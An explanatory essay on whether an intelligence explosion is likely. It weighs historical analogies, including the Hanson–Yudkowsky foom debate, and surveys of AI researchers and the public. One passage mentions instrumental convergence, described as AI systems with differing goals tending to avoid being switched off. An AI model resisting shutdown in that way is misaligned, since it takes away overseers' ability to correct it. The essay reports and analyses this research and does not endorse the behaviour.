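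All these figures are chances of human-level AI, not of an intelligence explosion, and they assume that human-level AI hasn't arrived yet, which Jensen Huang would dispute. Someone who accepts the 12 per cent and thinks human-level AI would have an even chance of setting off an explosion would put the chance of an explosion at about 6 per cent, while someone who accepts the same 12 per cent but is sure that r is below 1 would put it near zero.

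### Predictions of the end of the world

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made a harsher comparison, to people who announce the end of the world, in a 2016 talk named after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He asks the audience to imagine that people in funny robes come to the door saying a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour of conversation, their case seems unanswerable. But they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and everything in your experience suggests they belong to a cult. Cegłowski thinks you should trust that experience over their argument.

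Cegłowski defends this approach with an observation from the blogger Scott Alexander, who as a young man read alternative histories by various cranks and found each of them convincing, as well as each rebuttal. Since the histories contradicted one another, Alexander concluded that he was too easy to persuade. For a reader like that, finding an argument convincing is poor evidence that it's right. Cegłowski suspects that very clever people may be especially vulnerable to such arguments, and especially good at persuading others.

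Cegłowski's outside cues include enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities, several different promises of immortality, and a community in which outlandish ideas earn credibility. He calls the result a religion, a comparison that sociologists have examined more carefully. Such cues can change while the claim stays the same. In 2016 Cegłowski could describe believers as an odd subculture with some rich friends. By 2026 Hinton and Bengio had put their names to a paper that calls an explosion possible. The cult-like appearance has gone, but the companies now have far more money at stake, which is a different reason for suspicion.

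*Response to Cegłowski on Superintelligence* (2017) answers with the example of the Wright brothers. Many people had wrongly believed they could fly, so anyone who bet against such claims would have done well until 1903 and then lost. The reply accepts that an idea's crankish appearance is evidence against it, but argues that this evidence should matter much less once somebody has examined the argument itself. That is right for a person who can examine it competently, but Cegłowski's point was that many of us can't and are bad at noticing when we can't.

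Cegłowski himself opens with a case in which the inside view worked. In 1945 physicists wondered whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. They did the calculation instead of dismissing the worry as one more prediction of doom, and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski says they could be confident because the laws of nuclear reactions were fairly well understood. There are no comparable laws of intelligence, so there is equally good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have calculated an explosion or to have ruled one out.

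It is also hard to judge the danger by counting failed doomsday predictions. People can only count them if the world hasn't ended, so they would see only failures whether the danger had been negligible or merely small. And the comparison fits only the belief that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic. Kurzweil isn't predicting the end of the world, although his promises of a transformed life may remind people of religion for other reasons.

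### Electricity and "normal technology"

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with inventions that changed the world slowly. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so its title is easy to misread. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, Narayanan said the transformation might be on the scale of electricity or the industrial revolutions. He and Kapoor disagree with proponents of an intelligence explosion mainly about how the transformation will happen and how long it will take.

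They separate inventing a method from making useful products, and both of these from the slower process of people adopting the products and reorganising their work around them. In slides with the same title as the essay, Narayanan uses the electrification of factories as an example. Factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around small motors on individual machines. If AI follows this pattern, its effects will also take decades, however impressive the models are.

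This argument is strong when applied to the economy but much weaker when applied to an intelligence explosion, because AI companies both build the tools and use them. They can have an AI system write code for the next one without first persuading a hospital or a law firm to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2025 that they rejected "fast takeoff" scenarios, but the history of electric motors can't justify that position, because motors were never used to design better motors.

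*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, stresses that the social effects of a technology are hard to predict from the technology alone. Most observers failed to foresee the effects of AI companions, for example, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised. In a July 2026 keynote in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan called the normal-technology framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one through recursive self-improvement. People who cite the electricity comparison as evidence against an explosion therefore need some other reason to expect none, because the comparison holds only if there is no explosion.

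Narayanan thinks he has other reasons, and he titled part of the talk "Why I'm not losing sleep over recursive self-improvement". *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay he and Kapoor published in August 2026, draws on two case studies. AI agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the scientists behind the original work rejected both results. This is evidence about the mechanism, so it is an inside view. Two cases are very few, and the "yet" in the title allows that agents may later succeed, but these cases are more relevant to the question of an explosion than a century of factory history.

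*AI is not normal technology* (2026), a critique of the essay, suggests that people like it mainly because they want it to be true, and its author admits to feeling the same. That may be so, but people can be right about something they want to be true. The journalist Derek Thompson ranks the essay among the best and wisest writing on AI, but he also asks what happens if it's wrong and AI that writes its own code begins to improve itself. When the Limitless Podcast staged a debate between Narayanan and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who argues that an explosion is close, it advertised a choice between a "new species" and another step like electricity or the internet. Listeners who accepted either description had already accepted most of that side's conclusion.

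### Hanson and Yudkowsky on growth and brains

The economist Robin Hanson starts from much rarer events. In late 2008, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a series of blog posts whether AI could improve itself very quickly, or go "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts in more than 700 pages.

Hanson compares an intelligence explosion with past occasions when world growth sped up and stayed faster. On his rough figures, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting. The economy then doubled about every thousand years under farming and about every 15 years under industry. Farming therefore sped growth up about 250-fold, and industry about 67-fold. Another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to between three weeks and three months. Hanson expected a jump of about that size, probably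 from software copies of human brains. By comparison, the extreme scenario that Clark presented to the IMF has the American economy growing about 9 per cent a year, which would double it in eight years.

Hanson is therefore an unusual sceptic, because he accepted a change as fast as many proponents imagine. An economy that doubled every month would fit years of progress into months. But he rejected the idea that one project would take over. Early in the debate, he gave less than a 1 per cent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky gave it more than 10 per cent.

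Hanson made his case with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its own tools to improve those same tools and keeps the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, also uses a toolmaker, a 3D-printer company, as an analogy for AI that develops its own successor.) Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding. He wrote that sets of tools sometimes improve one another in a burst, but that these bursts usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in history had been large and lasting enough to change world growth rates substantially.

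The closest real example Hanson knew was the work of the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and he then led a skilled team that used its own tools to build better ones. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was a good candidate for a small group that could use a head start to pull far ahead of everyone else, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

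Yudkowsky thought the loop in Engelbart's laboratory was too weak. He said human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't because of the way early gains build on themselves and because of "recursivity", his term for the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and couldn't see why AIs would gain more from early success than human teams with tools. Engelbart is only one case, and his team still did all its thinking with human brains, which makes him a weaker precedent for AI that does the thinking. But Hanson's point about thousands of small insights still holds, because someone or something has to find them.

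Yudkowsky preferred to compare an intelligence explosion with the emergence of human brains, while Vinge compared it with the rise of humankind and Bostrom with humans and gorillas. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and built on much the same plan, yet chimpanzees now survive only where people let them. This suggests that a modest change in a mind can bring an enormous change in power. But it happened only once, over hundreds of thousands of years, and early humans did not redesign their own brains. Yudkowsky expected AI to go faster because it could work on its own design, but that argument relies on the mechanism of self-improvement rather than the precedent of human brains.

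Cegłowski draws the opposite lesson from dealings between humans and animals. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns set out to kill large numbers of emus, but the emus scattered and the soldiers failed. The example illustrates the limits of intelligence in a single campaign well, but it supports his case less over a longer period, because the emus never threatened human control of Australia.

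Hanson and Yudkowsky's underlying disagreement was about what should count as a good reason. Hanson said he was using abstractions from the economics of growth and innovation that had proved useful on familiar cases, rather than relying on surface resemblance. He wanted Yudkowsky's concepts to pass the same test before anyone applied them to something as remote as superintelligence. Yudkowsky replied that the outside view works when a new case has the same causes as the old ones. When a new mechanism appears, he argued, the old statistics no longer apply, and people can only reason cautiously about causes, which he called the "weak inside view". In one post he imagined two observers who have never seen intelligence arguing about what the first humans might do. The sceptical one points to how slowly evolution has always worked.

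Neither rule is safe in every case. A really new mechanism has no familiar cases to test it on, so Hanson's standard would delay belief until the event was under way. But anyone with a bad business plan can claim that a new mechanism exempts them from the statistics, and Yudkowsky conceded that people seeking venture capital have a motive to exaggerate.

Hanson and Yudkowsky came closer to a testable claim when Hanson listed the conditions that let one competitor pull far ahead of the others. Rivals stay close when information leaks, and when they share technical standards or depend on one another for supplies. The earliest form of life seems to have eliminated every alternative, whereas farming and industry spread their advantages more evenly, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky agreed with all these factors and added more. So if the leading AI company's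 methods reach its rivals within months, that is evidence against a takeover by one project, though the whole field might still accelerate together, as Hanson expected.

### How much the comparisons can settle

Daniel Kokotajlo has complained that people now use "outside view" for almost any way of avoiding an argument about mechanisms. He has heard it applied to extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, adjusting for a suspected bias, and feeling that an idea is too weird. One model of AI timelines appears on both his list of supposed outside views and his list of supposed inside views. He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses he saw involved a reference class, and recommended that people drop the term and name the method they mean. Others thought this too drastic and suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that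 there are many.

He worried that all these methods are given credit for Kahneman's evidence, which is about counting similar cases. Cegłowski's story of visitors in robes is a fair example. It is persuasive, but Cegłowski doesn't count how many strange movements with clever arguments have turned out to be right, so it provides no frequency to use.

Under Yudkowsky's stricter test, a comparison is merely an analogy if the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from one another. Comparing AI that does its own research with electricity and the internet probably fails this test, because neither of them did any research. The comparison with Hanson's class does better, because hunting, farming and industry have so little in common. But their differences also make it hard to believe that they reveal a law about the next episode.

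Freitas-Groff (2023) estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2070 at anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted reference classes. For AI gaining control of the resources that humans now control, the range was 5 to 60 per cent. These estimates concern danger from AI rather than an intelligence explosion, but good precedents for an explosion are no easier to find. Narayanan and Kapoor titled a 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The width of Freitas-Groff's ranges supports their complaint about precision, but it also makes it hard to defend treating the chance as zero.

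We can still use the past to answer some narrower questions. World growth has sped up dramatically before, so we can't reject an explosion by claiming that growth is always steady. Powerful inventions have taken decades to spread, so everyone's life might not change in the same year as the software. But we can't get a value of r from history for a world in which AI does the research.

A person who can't decide between the classes can give each a weight. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that failed doomsdays are the right comparison, and would then put the chance of an explosion at 0.1 per cent. They give the other 10 per cent to Hanson's growth shifts, and would then put the chance at 30 per cent. Their overall estimate is about 3.1 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the comparison they think is probably wrong. They could lower the estimate if they became surer that AI is unlike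 farming and industry, but to find out whether it is, they would have to look at what AI systems can do in a laboratory.

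## Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys asking people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals about an intelligence explosion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the largest survey, which took place in October 2023.

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts emailed 20,066 people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues. It paid participants $50 and received responses from 2,778 people, or 15 per cent of the working addresses. To keep the survey short, it gave each person a random selection of the questions, so only about 300 people answered any one question about an intelligence explosion.

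### What researchers think of the argument

AI Impacts described the argument to 299 researchers. If AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. In less than five years, this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. The researchers then rated how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct":

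| Answer | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

Twenty-nine per cent leaned towards the argument and 47 per cent leaned against it. The remaining 24 per cent chose an even chance, so the results can be summarised in opposite ways. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, point out that a majority (53 per cent) chose an even chance or better, but 71 per cent chose an even chance or worse.

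About 68 per cent of these researchers chose one of the three middle answers. At most 32 per cent could have been close to certain either way, and the share was probably smaller, because "quite unlikely" included anyone who put the chance at 19 per cent. Michael Nielsen, by contrast, met people who were certain that the idea was nonsense or certain that it was a central concern of humanity, perhaps because people with strong views were more likely to raise the subject with him. Few respondents saw themselves as outsiders. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when human-level AI would arrive, only 10 per cent said "a lot".

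The question doesn't measure belief in an imminent explosion. Someone who doubts that AI will ever do nearly all research could rate the argument at 90 per cent and still never expect to see an explosion. The word "could" also makes the argument easier to accept. But the argument is harder to accept in another way, because it covers technology in general and not only AI. A researcher who agrees with Kevin Kelly that experiments take time might reject a tenfold speed-up in all technology and still expect runaway improvement in AI software.

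AI Impacts asked other respondents two questions, telling them to assume that human-level AI would eventually exist. One group of 298 estimated the chance of a dramatic speed-up in technology, for example by a factor of ten. Their median was 20 per cent within two years of human-level AI and 80 per cent within thirty years. Another 282 estimated the chance of machines vastly better than humans at all professions, and their medians for the same periods were 10 and 60 per cent. The typical researcher therefore thought a fast takeoff unlikely but expected a dramatic speed-up within thirty years of human-level AI. A journalist could cite these answers as evidence for or against an intelligence explosion, depending on the time limit chosen.

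Combining these answers with the researchers' forecasts for human-level AI gives a rough probability of an explosion that is both fast and soon. In October 2023, their combined forecast put the chance of human-level AI at 10 per cent by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2047. If there is a 20 per cent chance of a tenfold speed-up within two years of its arrival, the chance of such a speed-up is about 2 per cent by 2029 and at least 10 per cent by 2049. This calculation mixes answers from different people and assumes that a speed-up is no more likely if human-level AI arrives early than if it arrives late. Still, it suggests that the researchers as a group saw an explosion in the 2020s as unlikely but possible.

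### Automating their own work

The researchers surveyed in 2023 did not share proponents' usual expectation that AI will take over AI research before most other jobs. They gave AI an even chance of being able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper within 19 years, and of being able to do every task that humans do within 24. When AI Impacts asked some of them to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often named a job in computing or mathematics.

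The researchers who expected AI research to be among the last work automated may have been right, or they may have overrated the difficulty of the work they knew best. If they were right, AI will have transformed most of the economy before it automates AI research, and an intelligence explosion can hardly come as a surprise from inside a few laboratories.

Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much AI progress would have been lost over the previous decade if only half as much of some input had been available. They thought slower falls in the cost of computing would have mattered most, and less researcher effort or less progress in algorithms least. If they are right, millions of AI researchers working on a fixed stock of computers would achieve less than proponents hope. But the differences were modest, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some people misunderstood the question,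 because surprisingly many answered 0 or 100 per cent. Estimates about halving a human workforce may also be a poor guide to the effect of multiplying it a thousandfold.

### Earlier dates, the same view of the explosion

Here are the four surveys and when people answered them. The forecast dates are the years by which the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers.

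| Answers collected | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Median rating of the explosion argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | About even |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | About even |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | About even |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | – |

AI Impacts first reported the 2022 survey's forecast date as 2059, in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, and small corrections later moved it to 2060.

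AI researchers' expected date for machines that can do every task barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved thirteen years earlier in the 2023 survey, little more than a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys. Yet the median rating of the intelligence explosion argument was the same in all three surveys, as were the medians for a tenfold speed-up. Among the questions about an explosion, only the median chance of vastly superhuman machines within thirty years of human-level AI changed, rising from 50 per cent in 2016 to 60 per cent in 2022 and 2023.

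One explanation is that researchers learned something from ChatGPT about how near human-level AI was, but very little about what would follow. That would be reasonable, because a fluent chatbot is weak evidence about r. Researchers who already thought that ideas get harder to find faster than AI could compensate had no reason to change their minds.

Another possible explanation is that the measure is too coarse to register a change. The "about even" answer covers twenty percentage points, and the 2023 median only just fell inside it, since 47 per cent of respondents chose something lower. If about 18 more sceptics had joined the 299 respondents, the median would have been "unlikely". The 2016 and 2022 samples were similar in size (232 and 386), so a real but moderate shift in opinion could easily have gone unnoticed.

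AI Impacts published the fourth and newest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but collected the answers in December 2024. Respondents could not have known how much of Anthropic's code AI would be writing by 2026, though knowing this alone might not have persuaded a sceptic. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a summary by the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the dates and the estimates of danger but not the answers to the questions about an intelligence explosion.

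*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) examines whether researchers' shorter forecasts reflect real progress or just an old habit of placing general AI 15 to 25 years in the future. Habit alone should have kept the distance about the same, but it fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024. The latest forecast is still within the 15-to-25-year range, however, so the next few surveys should be more informative. If researchers in 2030 still place general AI 18 years away, habit will look like a much more plausible explanation. Each survey also draws a new sample, so it can't show whether individuals changed their minds, which is why the Forecasting Research Institute questions the same panel of experts repeatedly.

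In a much smaller poll from 1 to 9 October 2026, the news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI. The Romanian site Playtech reports in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* that 26.2 per cent said recursive self-improvement already existed and another 21.4 per cent expected it within two years. Only 2.9 per cent said it would never happen.

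This result doesn't show that opinion has changed suddenly since 2023. The poll defined recursive self-improvement as a system that helps to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human help. That definition doesn't require the process to speed up, so a person who thinks r is one half could accept it. Only 5.9 per cent thought superintelligence already existed. With 103 respondents, the 26.2 per cent could be off by eight or nine points through chance alone.

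### How much the wording moves the answers

The two columns of dates in the table differ by decades, although they describe nearly the same event. In October 2023, respondents asked about "every task" gave 2047, while those asked about "every occupation" gave 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every job. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to the two versions, so the 69-year gap must come from the questions.

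Grace and colleagues don't know why researchers gave later dates for automating all occupations than for automating all tasks. Before giving a date for all occupations, researchers had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then about a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may make full automation seem more remote than reading the abstract phrase "every task". Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some researchers may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or may have imagined employers actually replacing their staff, though the instructions were to consider only whether this would be feasible.

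Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are asked for a year or a probability. Half were given a probability and named the year by which human-level AI would be that likely to exist. The other half were given a year and estimated the probability that it would exist by then. The 50 per cent date was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. AI Impacts gave the two equal weight and arrived at 2047. Using only one method would have given 2040 or 2057.

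Framing effects this large are a reason not to treat any of the dates as something experts know. Most respondents probably had no date in mind and worked one out when AI Impacts asked. Comparisons between years are more reliable, because AI Impacts kept the wording almost identical, and the dates from both versions moved earlier between 2022 and 2024.

Answers about an intelligence explosion may be just as sensitive to how the question is asked. The median researcher gave the argument about an even chance of being right when it described what a feedback loop "could" do in less than five years, but gave a dramatic speed-up only a 20 per cent chance when the question set a limit of two years. The difference might come from the three extra years, the word "could", or the fact that one question presents a chain of reasoning while the other only asks for a number. Because the two questions differ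 in all three ways, we can't tell from these surveys how much each one matters.

When more than 4,000 AI researchers were asked an open question about their main concern, only 3 per cent named existential risk, according to Portfolio. In AI Impacts' fourth survey, 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. A person can hold both views, thinking such a catastrophe quite possible but worrying more about something else. These answers concern danger rather than an intelligence explosion, but many researchers may likewise take an explosion seriously only when asked for its probability.

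### Whether senior researchers are more sceptical

It would be convenient if the most distinguished researchers agreed with one another, because everyone else could then defer to them. AI Impacts compared groups in the 2023 survey by the share who gave at least a 5 per cent chance to "extremely bad" long-run effects from human-level AI, with human extinction as the example:

| Group | Gave at least 5% |
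|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| At least 100 citations | 62.3% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| At least 5 years in current field | 54.4% |
| At least 10 years | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years | 48.0% |

Researchers' views of the danger barely varied with how often they had been cited. Those with more than 10,000 citations were within two points of the whole group, which contradicts both the belief that serious scientists dismiss the danger and the belief that the best-informed scientists are unusually alarmed.

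Years in the field seem to matter more. Part of the effect is hidden because the group with at least five years' experience includes everyone with twenty. The median respondent had worked in their area for five years, so about half should belong in the five-year group. If so, the other half must have been at about 61 per cent, 13 points above the veterans, to produce the overall average.

Experience could have this effect if researchers who lived through earlier waves of enthusiasm learned to discount dramatic claims. But the veterans also chose the field when its prospects seemed much more modest. Many newcomers arrived after 2018, and some may have come because they already expected AI to change the world. In that case, the gap would reflect who joins the field rather than what they learn there.

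These figures measure expected harm, so someone who is sure that an explosion is coming and will go well would fall below the 5 per cent line, along with someone who dismisses the idea. AI Impacts has released the anonymised answers, so anyone could sort the ratings of the explosion argument by seniority in the same way, although a group of 299 would contain few people with twenty years' experience.

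Seniority accounts for very little of the disagreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which compares researchers' answers with those of AI models, reports that the middle 90 per cent of researchers gave answers from 0 to 70 per cent on a related question about extinction. Knowing that someone has worked in AI for twenty years would hardly help predict their answer.

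Researchers' forecasts vary with where they studied. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI about 11 years earlier than the others did, and a similar difference between them and North Americans appeared in 2016 and 2022. The two groups publish at the same conferences and can read the same papers, so the difference probably has something to do with the culture, teachers or colleagues around them, though the survey can't show which.

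### Familiarity with the arguments

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that their views clustered around two pictures of AI, a controllable tool and an uncontrollable agent. Although 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with concepts like this.

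Field thinks that explaining the concepts better would help, which assumes that knowledge leads to concern. It may well, but concern could also lead to knowledge, because a researcher who is already worried has a reason to read about the subject and learn its vocabulary, while a colleague who finds the idea ridiculous does not. Both could also come from the company people keep. Someone who shares an office with AI safety researchers will hear their terms and may absorb their worries too, so familiarity with the jargon is partly a measure of how much time a person has spent around the group.

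AI Impacts has some evidence that concern doesn't depend on study. Its survey asked researchers how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about this only a little or very little gave a median 5 per cent chance of extinction or a similar disaster, the same as respondents overall, according to Grace in the *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. Thinking about the subject might increase concern, or concerned people might be more likely to think about it, but moderate concern is common even among those who have given it little thought. Testing whether learning the concepts changes minds would require teaching them to randomly chosen researchers.

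In 2023, 55 per cent of AI researchers surveyed said that concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Sceptics and worried researchers can each accuse the other of ignorance with some justification, because they mean different things by knowledge. Sceptics know how the systems work and think that anyone who did would worry less, while worried researchers have read the arguments about what such systems might do and think that sceptics haven't.

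### Who answers, and who counts as an expert

The response rate for AI Impacts' surveys was 15 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in the fourth survey. This is fairly normal for surveys this large but leaves plenty of room for self-selection. People who find the future of AI exciting or frightening might be more willing to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey about it than people who find such speculation a waste of time.

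Grace argues that this can't have distorted the results much. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Of those who answered any question, 95 per cent reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Only about 10 per cent said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts has links with the AI safety community, but invitations with different logos got similar response rates.

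This is a good defence of the 5 per cent median for extinction, which holds even if we leave out everyone who had thought much about the subject. The median for an intelligence explosion is less secure, because six more sceptics for every hundred respondents would have moved it into the "unlikely" band. Researchers with over 1,000 citations responded at 69 per cent of the usual rate and women at 66 per cent, but we don't know what the people who didn't respond think about a feedback loop.

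The choice of whom to invite can affect a survey's results just as much. In an older survey, from 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom wrote to 549 people in four groups and got 170 answers. Of these, 72 came from people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford, and only 29 from the hundred most-cited authors in AI. The survey defined human-level AI as machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The combined median date for an even chance of such AI was 2040. The combined median probability of superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI was 75 per cent, but the most-cited authors gave 50 per cent. For superintelligence within two years, the figures were 10 and 5 per cent.

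AI Impacts avoids this by writing to everyone it can reach who has published at certain venues. That rule includes a student who co-authored one paper but leaves out an economist who has spent years measuring returns to research. The economist may know more about whether r is above 1, while the student knows more about training neural networks, and neither is likely to be a trained forecaster.

The rule also probably under-represents staff at leading AI companies, who are among the people closest to the supposed loop, because those companies now publish less at these venues. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports 25 interviews in which academics expressed more doubt about explosive growth than company researchers did. The fourth survey could therefore make researchers as a whole look more sceptical than they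 are. Company researchers have seen systems that outsiders haven't, but their careers, and often a good deal of money, depend on those systems being important.

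## Opinion polls of the public

Most opinion polls on AI ask about its dangers, its speed or government policy, but a few ask about superintelligence or its date.

The most relevant poll is a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025 and commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) includes the descriptions that respondents read. The descriptions defined "expert-level AI" as performing as well as skilled humans across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI" as significantly exceeding the best humans at virtually all intellectual work. The second description added that many AI researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, because the systems could speed up their own improvement.

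Few respondents expected expert-level AI to lead quickly to superhuman AI, even though they had just read that many researchers thought it could. That description was rather one-sided, since the typical researcher in AI Impacts' surveys gave only a 10 per cent chance of vastly superhuman machines within two years of human-level AI. This result is the closest thing to a measure of public opinion on the intelligence explosion, and it shows mostly rejection.

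In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 49 per cent of the same respondents thought expert-level AI would arrive within two years, and 49 per cent thought superhuman AI would arrive within five. The typical respondent therefore expected a gap of about three years between the two, which is too long for an intelligence explosion that takes months.

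The Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, which draws on a survey about AI, morality and sentience, reports that the median American expected artificial general intelligence in two years and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. Taken literally, this means that superintelligence arrives at the same time as human-level AI, the fastest takeoff possible. But the survey did not define the terms, and respondents expected general intelligence before human-level AI, though many specialists use the two names for roughly the same thing. Respondents may simply have thought that "human-level AI" sounded more advanced.

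### Agreeing with both sides

Between 23 and 27 October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely each of five predictions was to come true "at some point in the future". The table gives the percentages who answered "very likely" or "somewhat likely".

| Prediction | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 61 | 64 | 57 | 64 |
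| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 64 | 62 | 68 | 65 |
| AI will become advanced enough to help solve problems like cancer and climate change | 60 | 61 | 66 | 57 |
| AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it | 63 | 59 | 66 | 66 |
| AI will destroy humanity | 53 | 48 | 56 | 57 |

The first and fourth predictions are hard to believe together, yet many people called both likely. Sixty-one per cent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63 per cent thought it likely that AI would become too advanced to control. Those figures add up to 124 per cent, so at least 24 per cent must have called both likely, assuming that everyone answered both questions, as nearly everyone did. The true figure could be much higher, and would be about 38 per cent if people's answers to the two questions were unrelated.

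By the same arithmetic, the overlap was at least 23 per cent among Democrats, 30 per cent among Republicans and 20 per cent in every age group.

Some of these people may have had a consistent view, since humans can lose control of things less intelligent than they are. However, the prediction was that AI's intellect would cause the loss of control. Others may have used "somewhat likely" to mean that something could well happen. Someone who gives the first prediction a 45 per cent chance and the fourth a 40 per cent chance could consistently call both somewhat likely. Only 22 per cent called the first "very likely" and 25 per cent the fourth, and these two groups may not overlap at all.

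A simpler explanation is that many people had no settled view and found each prediction reasonable when they read it. Between 53 and 64 per cent agreed with each of the five, whether it was hopeful, frightening or dismissive of AI. People tend to agree with statements presented one at a time, and this poll offered no "not sure" option. A journalist could use the poll to report that most Americans think AI will never outsmart us, or that most think it will escape our control. To find out which view people find more likely, a pollster would have to make them choose between the two or give each a probability.

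In the Future of Life Institute's survey, which had ended about three weeks earlier, 67 per cent expected somebody to develop superhuman AI. Both polls aimed to represent American adults, so unless opinion changed very quickly, many people of the same sort must have said in one poll that AI will far exceed human intelligence and in the other that it will never surpass it. The wording probably mattered a good deal, because the institute's respondents had just read that Meta and OpenAI intended to build such systems.

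Some people also support incompatible policies. In the institute's survey, 52 per cent of respondents who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development of advanced AI. Even more of them supported heavily regulated development, the most popular approach in this group, so at least a few must have supported both.

### How many people expect AI to end humanity

The share of Americans who think AI will destroy humanity varies widely from poll to poll. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, it was 53 per cent among both registered voters and all adults. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, and 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

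The difference probably comes from the questions rather than from fear halving in seven months, since other polls found worry about AI growing. "AI will destroy humanity" appeared at the end of a list of bold predictions about the distant future, and the word "extinct" may have made people think more carefully about what they were being asked to believe.

Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026 about the risk of AI destroying humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly do so, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Kommersant's *Politico* (2026) adds these figures together and says in its headline that 63 per cent of Americans believe in the likelihood of an AI apocalypse. But people who see a moderate risk may think an apocalypse unlikely,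 and without them the total is 37 per cent.

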